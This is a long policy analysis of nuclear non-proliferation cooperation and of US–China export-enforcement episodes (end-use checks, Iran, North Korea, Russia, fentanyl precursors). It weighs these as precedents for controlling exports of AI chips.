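The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. The other members promise not to acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. These inspections and the record-keeping that goes with them are called safeguards.

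The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam against American troops. Soviet leaders particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons from West Germany, and American leaders thought that each new nuclear power would make nuclear war more likely. The treaty committed both countries to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline for giving up weapons.

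Article III of the treaty forbids members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply to the material. The article does not list the equipment, so a committee of exporting countries under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose sale triggered the requirement for safeguards.

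The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes two weaknesses in this system. The list covered goods but not technology, such as how to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. France, an important exporter, had refused to sign the treaty, so it could sell what the others withheld without requiring safeguards.

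India exposed the problem in May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device. Canada had sold India the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that the American safeguards had been "lousy".

### How the suppliers agreed

Kissinger's advisers offered him a choice between a large public conference and a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters. He chose the meeting and had his officials approach Moscow early. The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, but it had sponsored the treaty and could become one. Seven governments met in London on 23 April 1975: the United States, Britain, Canada, West Germany, France, Japan and the Soviet Union. They founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

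*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, a note to Kissinger, describes the conditions of supply on which the seven broadly agreed. A buyer would have to accept these conditions before a supplier would sell. For example, if a country wanted to buy a reactor that was on the list, its government would have to promise not to use the reactor to make a nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on it, and protect it against theft. If the buyer later passed the reactor on, the next owner would have to accept the same terms.

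Such a system works only if a buyer who refuses the terms can't go to another supplier. That gave France great influence. French officials feared that poorer countries would see the group as a "cartel" of nuclear powers, and France joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. Elliott and Lodal report that the other governments, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than France would.

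The main dispute was over whether a buyer of sensitive technology should put its whole nuclear programme under safeguards, including anything it had built itself. Canada wanted this and France opposed it. A British file summarised in NonproArchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023) records that Britain and the Soviet Union, though Cold War enemies, later proposed the stricter rule together, and that most delegations supported it but the French did not.

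The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members could not agree on next steps. It resumed after the 1990–91 Gulf War, when Western governments discovered how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced, and then adopted the stricter rule. Its guidelines have never been legally binding. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. George Vest, one of its American founders, thought the original guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing weapons with its own technology.

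During those years the United States and its allies also restricted exports of advanced computers and many other goods to the Soviet Union, through a committee known as CoCom. Soviet agents bought some of those computers through front companies. Moscow was therefore evading one set of American-led export controls while helping to run another. This is good evidence against the argument that China can't help police exports to others as long as Washington restricts exports to China.

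But Moscow could build its own reactors and enrich its own uranium, so a strict rule on nuclear exports did it little harm. The nuclear rules did not cover the computers it smuggled. Chinese companies, by contrast, are smuggling the same chips that Washington would like China to help control.

### How China came in

China tested its first bomb in 1964 and initially denounced the treaty as a plot by the superpowers to preserve their monopoly. By the 1980s it wanted foreign nuclear technology, and in 1984 it joined the IAEA. It joined the treaty in March 1992, while it was trying to recover from its diplomatic isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France had announced in 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. China also gave up little by joining, since the treaty let it keep its weapons.

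American pressure is easier to see in China's next step. The two countries had signed an agreement on civilian nuclear trade in 1985, but Congress would not let American companies sell reactors to China until the president certified that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. Then American intelligence found that a Chinese state company had sold about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for enrichment machines, to a laboratory in Pakistan. The United States held up export financing for China, and in May 1996 China promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards.

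In 1997 China agreed to limit its nuclear trade with third countries in return for access to American reactors. It issued its first detailed regulations on nuclear exports, told Washington it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran and, in October, joined the Zangger Committee. During Jiang Zemin's visit that month, President Clinton announced that he would make the certification, and the trade agreement took effect in March 1998.

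When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004, it was planning many more nuclear power stations and wanted foreign designs for some of them. Its reputation had also suffered because inspectors in Libya had just found bomb plans, apparently Chinese, that had come through the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. As a member, China would have to refuse nuclear exports to most countries that did not accept safeguards on their whole programme.

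Pakistan did not accept international safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, but China continued to supply it. Beijing signed a contract for a second reactor at the Pakistani site of Chashma shortly before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It later built two more there, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them, which the United States disputed. China greatly strengthened its nuclear export controls between 1992 and 2004, but it still made an exception for Pakistan, its closest partner.

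China wanted nuclear reactors in 1997, and the United States could offer them. The closest equivalent today would be easier access to advanced chips. The Trump administration has been willing to sell China some, but it has not offered them in return for help preventing diversion.

### Keeping weapons from non-state actors

The treaty and the suppliers' guidelines dealt mainly with governments. After the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure of Khan's network, the United Nations Security Council addressed non-state actors in Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution binds all member states.

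The resolution requires each country to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. Each country must also account for and protect related materials, police its borders, and control exports, transit and re-export, including by checking end users. A Council committee collects reports on what countries have done and matches countries that need help with those that offer it. The committee can't punish countries that do too little, and many poorer countries have been slow to pass the necessary laws.

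The resolution defines a non-state actor as any person or body not acting under the lawful authority of a state. This covers Hamas, a criminal gang and a lone chemist, so the Council did not have to agree on which groups were terrorists. Using the same definition for AI chips would remove much of the dispute described earlier over whom to put on a list, but it would be far too broad, because most chip buyers are private companies, whereas no private person has a legitimate need for a nuclear weapon.

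China voted for the resolution but would not accept language that might authorise countries to stop ships at sea, so the American drafters removed it. China had similar objections to the Proliferation Security Initiative, which President George W. Bush launched in May 2003. Participating governments commit to searching and seizing shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods where national and international law allow it. More than 100 countries now support the initiative, including Russia, which joined in 2004.

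Beijing said it shared the aim but doubted that such interceptions would always be legal. It also had reason to expect that North Korea, its neighbour and ally, would be a main target. China was therefore willing to make and enforce its own laws under a United Nations resolution, but not to join an American-led group that might stop other countries' ships. Beijing would probably be more open to a proposal on chips if each government acted at its own ports.

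### The reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

The closest precedent for joint action on chips is a project to replace the fuel in small Chinese-built research reactors. China built nine of them, four at home and one each in Ghana, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Syria, according to the IAEA's *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation*. Each runs at only 30 kilowatts, enough for teaching and analysing samples. Each original core held about one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade.

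Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, explain why terrorists might want the highly enriched uranium that fuels some research reactors. It suits the simplest design of bomb. It is only weakly radioactive, so a thief could handle it fairly safely and border guards would have trouble detecting it. Research reactors are also often on university campuses with little security.

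American and Chinese officials agreed at an industry meeting in Beijing in 2009 to deal with these reactors, and worked out a bargain over the following year. The United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China for testing new cores. China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied.

Ghana and Nigeria replaced reactor fuel that could be used in a bomb without giving up any research. Engineers reduced the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 90 to 13 per cent, so that nobody could use it directly in a weapon, and put almost ten times as much uranium into each core. Each core then held over a third more uranium-235 than before and produced the same flow of neutrons for experiments.

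Ghana was the first to convert its reactor from highly enriched to low-enriched uranium. *Completion of Ghana's MNSR Conversion from HEU to LEU* (Odoi, Aboh and colleagues, 2017) describes more than ten years of work, starting with feasibility studies in 2006. The operators shut the reactor down on 1 July 2016 and removed the old core in late August. A Chinese team arrived the next summer to install the new core, which began a chain reaction on 13 July 2017. The old fuel left for China at the end of August 2017.

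The work was divided among five foreign participants as well as Ghana's own engineers:

| Participant | Main tasks in Ghana |
|---|---|
| China | Made and tested the new fuel, installed it, took back the old core |
| United States | Provided computer codes, training, money and transport for the new fuel |
| Russia | Supplied the outer transport container and arranged the aircraft |
| Czech Republic | Supplied the cask for the old fuel |
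| IAEA | Organised studies and meetings, provided experts and money |

Nuclear Engineering International put the cost of the Ghanaian project at more than $20 million, a figure that other published accounts do not confirm.

Converting Nigeria's reactor, at Ahmadu Bello University, was more urgent because of violence in the surrounding Kaduna region and the threat from the Islamist group Boko Haram. Ahmed and Jonah (2018) report in *Conversion of Nigeria's MNSR And Lessons Learned From Operator Perspective* that the centre running the reactor signed contracts with two American laboratories. Nigeria formally asked the IAEA for help in January 2016. Nigeria, China and the IAEA then endorsed an agreement to supply the new fuel.

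The removal nearly failed, according to Defense News' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material out of Nigeria* (2019). The team was waiting in Ghana on 20 October 2018 when the governor of Kaduna imposed a curfew after violence killed dozens of people. American diplomats obtained an exemption two days later, but for security reasons the team had to do several days' work in 24 hours. A Russian cargo plane landed at 1.30 a.m. on 23 October, and the team removed the core that day, protected by Nigerian soldiers and American security officers. The fuel stayed at the site under guard for another five weeks while officials arranged permission to fly over other countries. It reached Shijiazhuang, China, on 6 December.

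Relations between the United States and China were bad at the time. Hours before the operation began, Trump threatened to enlarge the American nuclear arsenal in a warning to China and other countries. By the time the fuel landed, the arrest of a Chinese technology executive in Canada had caused a new dispute. Neither event stopped the work. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House nuclear official, told Defense News that laboratories and engineers in the two countries had generally kept working well together while their leaders quarrelled.

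The removal cost about $5.5 million. The United States paid $4.3 million, Britain $900,000 and Norway $290,000. China contributed no money to this part of the project, but it made the new fuel and took back the old fuel. American officials accepted that they would not know what China did with the uranium afterwards, because China already had nuclear weapons and another kilogram would make little difference.

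The amounts were small. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for how much someone might need to make a bomb, and all nine reactors together originally held about nine kilograms of highly enriched fuel. The NNSA, the American agency in charge of the removal, said that by 2018 it had removed or accounted for more than 6,725 kilograms of weapons-usable material worldwide (NNSA, 2018). About two kilograms of that came from Ghana and Nigeria. A thief could still have combined the fuel from either country with material from elsewhere, or spread it with ordinary explosives.

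The project also went furthest in countries that had good relations with both governments. Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress noted that the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria still had their original type of fuel in June 2020. Syria had asked the IAEA for help, so its government was not simply refusing. Still, the United States and China had not removed the uranium from the places where it would have worried Washington most.

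### Training, smuggling and weapon locks

The reactor project was part of wider cooperation on nuclear security. The two governments agreed in 2010 to set up a training centre in Beijing (Sandia LabNews) and opened it on 18 March 2016. China paid 65 per cent of the cost and the United States 35 per cent, according to China Daily (2016). The centre has laboratories and test sites where staff from nuclear facilities practise protecting material and responding to attacks. By the time it opened, American and Chinese specialists had held more than 50 training courses and exchanges, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2016).

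Two weeks later Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to cooperate on more than training. In the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2016), they committed their governments to keeping nuclear material from "terrorists, criminals, or other unauthorized actors". They also promised to seek closer cooperation in investigating smuggling networks, recovering material and prosecuting smugglers. Officials held their first meeting on nuclear smuggling in Beijing in October 2016, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The First China-U.S. Counter Nuclear Smuggling Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2016). If "AI chips" replaced "nuclear material", the joint statement would be a fairly complete agreement on keeping chips from non-state actors. The actual statement did not commit either side to share particular intelligence or to let the other inspect anything.

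The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* observes that even in this friendlier period, the cooperation reached every area except the military one, which arguably mattered most.

The United States has sometimes helped a rival guard its nuclear weapons themselves. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security Without Diffusing Technology?* (2025) discusses permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Washington shared this technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch, but did not share it with China or Pakistan. RAND thinks that earlier contacts between experts made cooperation with Moscow possible, and that the lack of such contacts hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances favoured it. American officials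 also feared that better control over its weapons would lead Pakistan to keep them closer to ready for use.

RAND concludes that American experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts now but avoid sharing technical methods that could also make Chinese AI more capable. It prefers subjects such as incident reporting and risk management. By the same reasoning, exchanging the names of front companies would be safer for Washington than jointly designing a security device for chips, because a list of companies contains no information about how to build a better processor.

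Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar programme as a precedent. Moscow accepted American help under the programme because it was short of money and it too feared the theft of its weapons material. As Russia recovered and relations worsened, it let the original agreement lapse in 2013, and it ended most of the remaining work on securing material soon after Russian forces seized Crimea. Cooperation of this kind can therefore end in a crisis, even though the Nigerian operation continued through a bad few months.

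### Why these efforts worked

In each successful case, the rivals could help without weakening themselves. The treaty let the Soviet Union and the United States keep their arsenals, and China lost nothing when Ghana changed its reactor fuel. Each government also had authority over what it was trying to control. China had supplied the reactors, and Odoi and colleagues note that the original supply agreement anticipated the return of the fuel. Beijing could similarly require its approval for resale of Huawei's Ascend chips, but it has no such authority over Nvidia's chips.

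The IAEA made the cooperation easier to accept because Ghana and Nigeria asked it for help, so neither China nor the United States appeared to be carrying out the other's policy. No comparable agency exists for chips. The work was also narrow, since everyone knew which reactors were involved, where they were and roughly how much uranium each contained. Even so, converting Ghana's reactor took over a decade.

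Someone usually had to offer an incentive as well. Washington offered China trade in reactors in 1997 and a test facility in the bargain over the research reactors. An appeal to the shared danger of terrorism might have started talks, but the record gives little reason to think it would have produced an agreement on its own.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

Few companies can make advanced chips, just as few countries could export reactors in 1975. A handful of suppliers could therefore agree on common conditions, and the condition on resale would suit chips well. The French example also shows that one important supplier can seriously weaken an agreement by staying out of it. If Washington and its allies imposed strict conditions on Nvidia's customers, a buyer could turn to Huawei, provided Huawei had chips to spare.

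The United States and China spent years on two reactor cores, while Nvidia and AMD asked for permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China alone. One core held about a twenty-fifth of the nuclear material in the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb, but a single server can already run a large open-weight model. The nuclear comparison fits industrial-scale AI training better, because that takes thousands of chips.

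Low-enriched fuel solved the problem in Ghana because it let scientists continue their experiments but was no use for a bomb. Nobody has found a similar substitute for chips, which have many ordinary uses. A slower chip would be less useful to a hospital as well as to a criminal. Controls on chips therefore have to depend on who is buying them and for what use, which is harder to establish than the enrichment of a fuel rod.

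Chips are hard to detect because they give off no radiation and look like other electronics, but highly enriched uranium is also hard to detect. Nuclear safeguards rely heavily on accounts of who holds how much, which inspectors compare with what they find. Governments could keep similar accounts for chips. Unlike uranium, however, a chip can be rented over a network by a customer on another continent, so even a perfect record of where every chip was would not reveal who was using it.

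Chips also become obsolete within years, while uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A government that fails to stop one shipment of chips gets another chance when the buyer needs newer ones. This helps against a state that wants to keep up with the leading developers, but much less against a gang that can manage with old chips.

Biological weapons may be a closer comparison, because the equipment is small and widespread and has legitimate uses. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan, notes that governments have struggled ever since to find a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Western governments learned its full scale mainly from defectors.

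## What happened when Washington asked Beijing to police exports?

Since the 1990s, Washington has asked Beijing to help police goods that private companies trade in large volumes, from computers to the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. These requests are closer to controlling AI chips than the reactor projects are, because they required Beijing to act against Chinese companies or let American officials inspect them. Beijing sometimes did both, but its cooperation seldom lasted long without interruption.

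### End-use checks

American officers began visiting Chinese buyers of controlled goods after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998, and the U.S. Department of Commerce had completed its hundredth check by January 2001. But the officers needed Chinese permission for each visit and for years had trouble getting it. Kenneth Juster, who then ran BIS, said the bureau needed to make routine checks in China to judge licence applications properly, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China*. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reported that the department had also checked few of the exports it licensed to countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002.

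In April 2004 the Commerce Department and MOFCOM exchanged letters setting out how visits by American teams would work and how officials would settle disagreements about them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) presented the agreement as part of a trade bargain that would allow more high-technology exports to China. Six months later Juster said that the teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions. In a speech reprinted in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), he also said that countries had an incentive to give BIS access, because it could license exports to them more flexibly than to countries that did not.

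The terms left MOFCOM with a lot of control. A December 2023 House committee report, summarised in Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*, criticised the requirement that checks in China take place within 180 days of shipment, when officers elsewhere have up to five years. A buyer could therefore keep the goods where they belonged for six months and then move them. Nazak Nikakhtar, a Commerce official in the first Trump administration, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

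China later allowed no checks for more than two years, according to *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024), Senate testimony by a senior enforcement official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS responded on 7 October 2022 with a timetable. If a government did not allow a check within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the unchecked company on its Unverified List. Suppliers to a listed company cannot use licence exceptions and must keep extra records. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List that day (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). They included the memory-chip maker YMTC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022).

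China then began to cooperate. BIS completed over 130 checks there within a year, and Kurland credited the new policy. But Matthew Axelrod, who wrote the policy, said in September 2024 that China had been more helpful since its coronavirus lockdowns ended, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The lockdowns might explain why the checks stopped, since officials everywhere were travelling less.

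The timing gives some support to Kurland. Beijing did not abandon its strict coronavirus policy until 7 December 2022. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023) reports that BIS was already noticing a better response from China that month. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* records that BIS also removed 27 entities from the Unverified List that month after verifying them. Officers must have done much of that checking while the restrictions were still in force. The same threat failed with Russia, and BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, but Russian companies already faced heavy sanctions and had little American trade left to lose.

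MOFCOM has a different explanation. When BIS listed the 31 companies, it also removed nine other Chinese companies it had been able to verify, which suggests that some cooperation had resumed before the new policy. MOFCOM said those removals proved that the two sides could find solutions through sincere cooperation, and it objected to the listings as an obstacle to normal trade. The two accounts are partly compatible, since in both, Chinese companies wanted to get off the list.

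US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023 and agreed with her Chinese counterpart to set up a regular exchange of information on export controls. Officials held the first meeting at China's Ministry of Commerce on 29 August. Raimondo said the exchange was meant to reduce misunderstanding of American policy and that she was not negotiating over national security. The ministry described the exchange as a way for each side to explain its system. No published smuggling case appears to have started with a tip from the exchange.

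By 2026 the main obstacle to end-use checks seemed to be in Washington. David Peters, who now heads enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing in February that he had "not yet seen evidence" of China blocking requests for extended periods, according to the Indian newspaper Lokmat Times. Members of Congress noted that the bureau had only 11 export control officers abroad, the same number Kurland had given two years earlier. Two of the officers were in Beijing and one in Hong Kong.

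The clearest evidence comes from Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The auditors counted the checks on delivered goods that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong together:

| Fiscal year | Shipments | Checks approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
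| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made about one check for every 10,000 shipments. That ratio makes the checking look somewhat worse than it was, because most of those shipments held ordinary goods that needed no licence. BIS's handling of the checks it chose is more worrying. Of the 642 in the table, 99 were still open months or years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. In 13 cases, the check had gone badly but BIS had not put the Chinese party on its internal watch list.

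The auditors blamed poor supervision at BIS for these failures. The bureau's software can't flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to look up each one by hand, and they learned of the 99 open cases only from the audit. BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. Even so, BIS might not be able to use more access if Beijing offered it now.

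### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, known to foreign customers as Karl Lee, ran a metals business in the Chinese port of Dalian. American officials accused him of supplying Iran's missile programme with special alloys, graphite and other materials. The Treasury sanctioned his company in 2006, and the Manhattan district attorney indicted him in 2009. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged him again and seized nearly $7 million, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. Li said his trade with Iran was legitimate.

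Leaked diplomatic cables show that American diplomats also worked privately, repeatedly giving Beijing details of particular shipments and asking officials to stop them. Chinese officials promised to look into some cases, but the Americans kept complaining about new deals. After the 2014 charges, China's Foreign Ministry said that China dealt severely with violations of its own export controls and opposed American sanctions on Chinese citizens under American law. China has never announced that it prosecuted Li.

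Li's associates apparently stayed in business. *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile Program* (Cheng, 2024) describes the case of Xiangjiang Qiao, whom American prosecutors charged in 2023 with buying isostatic graphite for Iran. Isostatic graphite is a dense form of carbon that withstands the heat inside a rocket nozzle. The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that published the study, criticises China for being slow to prosecute or extradite Li and his associates. The complaint about extradition is weak, because Chinese law forbids the government to hand over its own citizens and the two countries have no extradition treaty. But Beijing could have tried Li at home, which was the help Washington needed most.

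Beijing had little to gain from arresting Li. Iran is a friendly state that sells China oil, and nobody in Washington publicly offered anything in return. American sanctions also targeted a small trader who did business mostly with Iran, so they did not threaten a company that mattered to the Chinese economy.

Chinese restraint on Iran has been selective. The *China-Iran Fact Sheet* (2026) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, finds no public evidence over the past two decades that China directly helped an Iranian nuclear weapons programme. Most allegations concern dual-use technology, missile materials and sanctions evasion. China seems to have kept its nuclear promises of the 1990s far better than it has controlled private brokers. In 2025, for example, two Iranian ships reportedly loaded about 1,000 tons of sodium perchlorate in China. The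 chemical is used to make solid rocket fuel, and The Strategist's *Helping Iran, China is a party in the war* repeats an estimate that this was enough for 260 medium-range missiles.

### North Korea

China acted more firmly against companies that traded with North Korea, at least for a time. In August 2016 American prosecutors reportedly went to Beijing twice with evidence against Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company on the North Korean border. They accused it of using front companies to handle money for a sanctioned North Korean bank. In September police in China's Liaoning province announced their own investigation, and the Americans unsealed their charges only after that. Beijing had stopped protecting the company, though its Foreign Ministry still objected to American "long-arm jurisdiction".

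Washington had passed on evidence about Li too, so private diplomacy alone can't explain the difference. North Korea had tested two nuclear devices in 2016, close enough to the border that people in north-eastern China felt the ground shake. The Security Council had also imposed broad sanctions that year with China's vote, so Beijing could act on an international obligation instead of an American law.

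Over the next year Washington asked China to cut off most of its trade with North Korea. President Trump said in April 2017 that China would get a better trade deal if it helped, and in June the Treasury moved to cut a Chinese bank, the Bank of Dandong, off from the American financial system. China then voted for three more rounds of sanctions. According to Chinese customs data, imports from North Korea fell by about 88 per cent in 2018 and exports to it by about a third. American threats, American offers and Beijing's fear of a war on its border probably all contributed, but nobody can say with much confidence how much each mattered.

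Enforcement weakened after Trump met Kim Jong Un in June 2018 and the danger of war receded. A Security Council panel of experts reported that ships were delivering North Korean coal in Chinese waters. China said it was enforcing the sanctions strictly and at great sacrifice to itself. It also argued that the sanctions were meant to lead to negotiations, and in December 2019 it joined Russia in proposing to relax them.

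The panel closed on 30 April 2024, after the Russian veto. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have since set up their own monitoring team. It can publish similar evidence, but Beijing can now dismiss the findings as the work of its rivals, because the new team, unlike the old panel, has no Chinese member and does not answer to a body in which China has a vote.

### Western chips in Russia

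Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies have asked China to stop their chips from reaching Russian weapons factories. Most are cheap, ordinary chips for guidance, radio and power supply, and Ukrainian investigators have found them in missiles and drones. American officials said in April 2024 that about 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023 had come from China, a figure that includes both Chinese chips and Western ones shipped through China. The New York Times calculated in July 2024 that nearly $4 billion of restricted chips had entered Russia since the invasion, many through companies in Hong Kong and mainland China.

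Hong Kong is convenient for smugglers because anyone can set up a company there quickly and the city enforces only United Nations sanctions. One case Kurland described to the Senate was that of Maxim Marchenko, a Russian living in Hong Kong. He used shell companies there to buy American micro-displays, which can go into rifle scopes and night-vision goggles, while hiding that they were for Russia. He pleaded guilty in an American court in 2024. The AI chip smugglers in Malaysia used much the same method.

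Beijing says it supplies weapons to neither side in the Ukraine war, strictly controls dual-use exports and has a right to normal trade with Russia. It points out that much of the equipment found in Russian weapons is American, and that the United States arms Ukraine. China restricted exports of some drones and drone parts from September 2023, saying it wanted to prevent their military use, but it did not agree to enforce Western chip controls.

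Threatening Chinese banks had more effect than appealing to Beijing. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Several Chinese banks then delayed or refused Russian payments because they wanted to protect their own access to dollars, even though their government had made no promise. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia were almost 16 per cent lower than a year earlier. Traders switched to smaller banks and middlemen, so the trade continued at a higher cost.

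### Fentanyl precursors

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. The chemicals used to make it, called precursors, are the nearest recent parallel to AI chips. Many have legitimate uses, thousands of private Chinese companies can make or sell them, and brokers ship them under false labels to criminal groups in Mexico. China has little fentanyl addiction.

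Until 2019, Chinese laboratories sold finished fentanyl directly to American customers by mail. When China banned one version of the drug, chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the new version legally. The United States therefore asked China to control fentanyl-related drugs as a class. Xi Jinping agreed on 1 December 2018, at the same dinner in Buenos Aires where Trump postponed a planned tariff increase, and the ban took effect on 1 May 2019. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China then fell almost to nothing. But Chinese brokers began supplying precursor chemicals to Mexican cartels, and the cartels made the drug themselves.

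Cooperation on precursors soon suffered from disputes over other issues. In May 2020 the Commerce Department put a forensic institute of the Chinese police on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials said this harmed drug control because the institute's site housed the national narcotics laboratory. On 5 August 2022 China suspended counternarcotics cooperation in retaliation for an unrelated visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

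Biden and Xi revived the cooperation when they met in California in November 2023. The next day, Washington took the institute off the Entity List, which Beijing saw as removing an obstacle that Washington had created. A joint working group met in Beijing in January 2024, and China began controlling three more precursors that September.

Trump returned to threats in 2025. He imposed a 10 per cent tariff on Chinese goods in February because of fentanyl and doubled it in March. China retaliated with its own tariffs. It also published a white paper listing what it had done about fentanyl, and argued that American demand was the root of the crisis. Trump and Xi settled the matter in Busan in October, when Trump agreed to halve the tariff. On 10 November China began to require export permits for 13 precursors sent to the United States, Mexico or Canada.

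China later extended the controls to three more chemicals in May 2026 and another two on 22 September, according to ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That brought the total to 18, according to Fortune's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S* (2026). The dates suggest that Beijing used the controls as goodwill gestures for summits. Five government agencies issued the May order about a week after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, and the September order came two days before Xi's visit to the White House.

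How much pressure remained by then is less clear. The Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* reported in May that the 10 per cent fentanyl tariff remained in place, but that the Supreme Court had struck down some of the administration's tariffs. If the fentanyl tariff had lost much of its force, Beijing kept cooperating anyway, perhaps to protect the wider trade truce.

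The police in both countries have also worked together on individual cases. In early May 2026 American officials gave China information about two Chinese suspects. Chinese police linked them to an investigation of their own and arrested 21 people in mid-August, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026). The case involved chemicals for synthetic cannabis, which two Americans had allegedly made and distributed to prison inmates. Although many of the chemicals were not on any control list, the police could act once they knew who was buying them. In August a Chinese court also convicted two men of trafficking precursors on the basis of an American tip from 2023.

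Arrests and lists do not show how much of the trade has stopped. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell from about 76,000 in 2023 to about 48,000 in 2024. Some researchers think a shortage of precursors contributed, along with better treatment and wider use of the overdose-reversal drug naloxone. But deaths began to fall in 2023, before the two governments resumed cooperation and long before the tariff bargain. The new permits also apply only to shipments to three countries, so a broker can avoid them by sending the chemicals through a fourth country, much as chip smugglers use Malaysia.

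### What moved Beijing

Nearly every time China helped, Washington had recently offered or threatened something specific:

| Episode | American offer | American threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use checks, 2004 | More high-tech exports | Stricter licensing | Regular visits |
| End-use checks, 2022 | Removal from the Unverified List | Entity List | Over 130 checks in a year |
| Li Fangwei | None made public | Sanctions and charges against Li | No announced prosecution |
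| North Korea, 2017 | Better trade terms | Sanctions on Chinese banks | Sharp fall in trade, then weaker enforcement |
| Chips for Russia | None made public | Sanctions on Chinese banks | Fewer payments for a time |
| Fentanyl, 2018–19 | Delay of a tariff increase | Higher tariffs | Ban on the whole class of drugs |
| Fentanyl, 2023 | Delisting of a police institute | None made public | Talks resumed |
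| Fentanyl, 2025 | Halving of a tariff | Keeping the tariff | Permits for 13 chemicals, later 18 |

China had a clear, direct interest only in the case of North Korea. That interest made Beijing willing to accept real economic costs, but enforcement weakened once the danger seemed to pass. With fentanyl, China cared little about the problem itself but a great deal about what it received in return. This is encouraging for an agreement on chips because it suggests that Beijing could act without sharing Washington's fear of a particular group. It also means that China would help only as long as it kept getting something in return.

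Threats worked best when Chinese companies or banks had valuable business with the United States and could see how to keep it. Under the 2022 policy, each company knew it could avoid the Entity List by getting MOFCOM to allow a visit. Li had no such business to protect and no such way out. This pressure could weaken if Chinese companies depend less on American technology, as Beijing wants them to.

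Eight episodes are too few to prove a rule, and Washington may have made offers mainly when it already expected Beijing to agree. Busan combined a threat with an inducement, so it is unclear which one Beijing was responding to.

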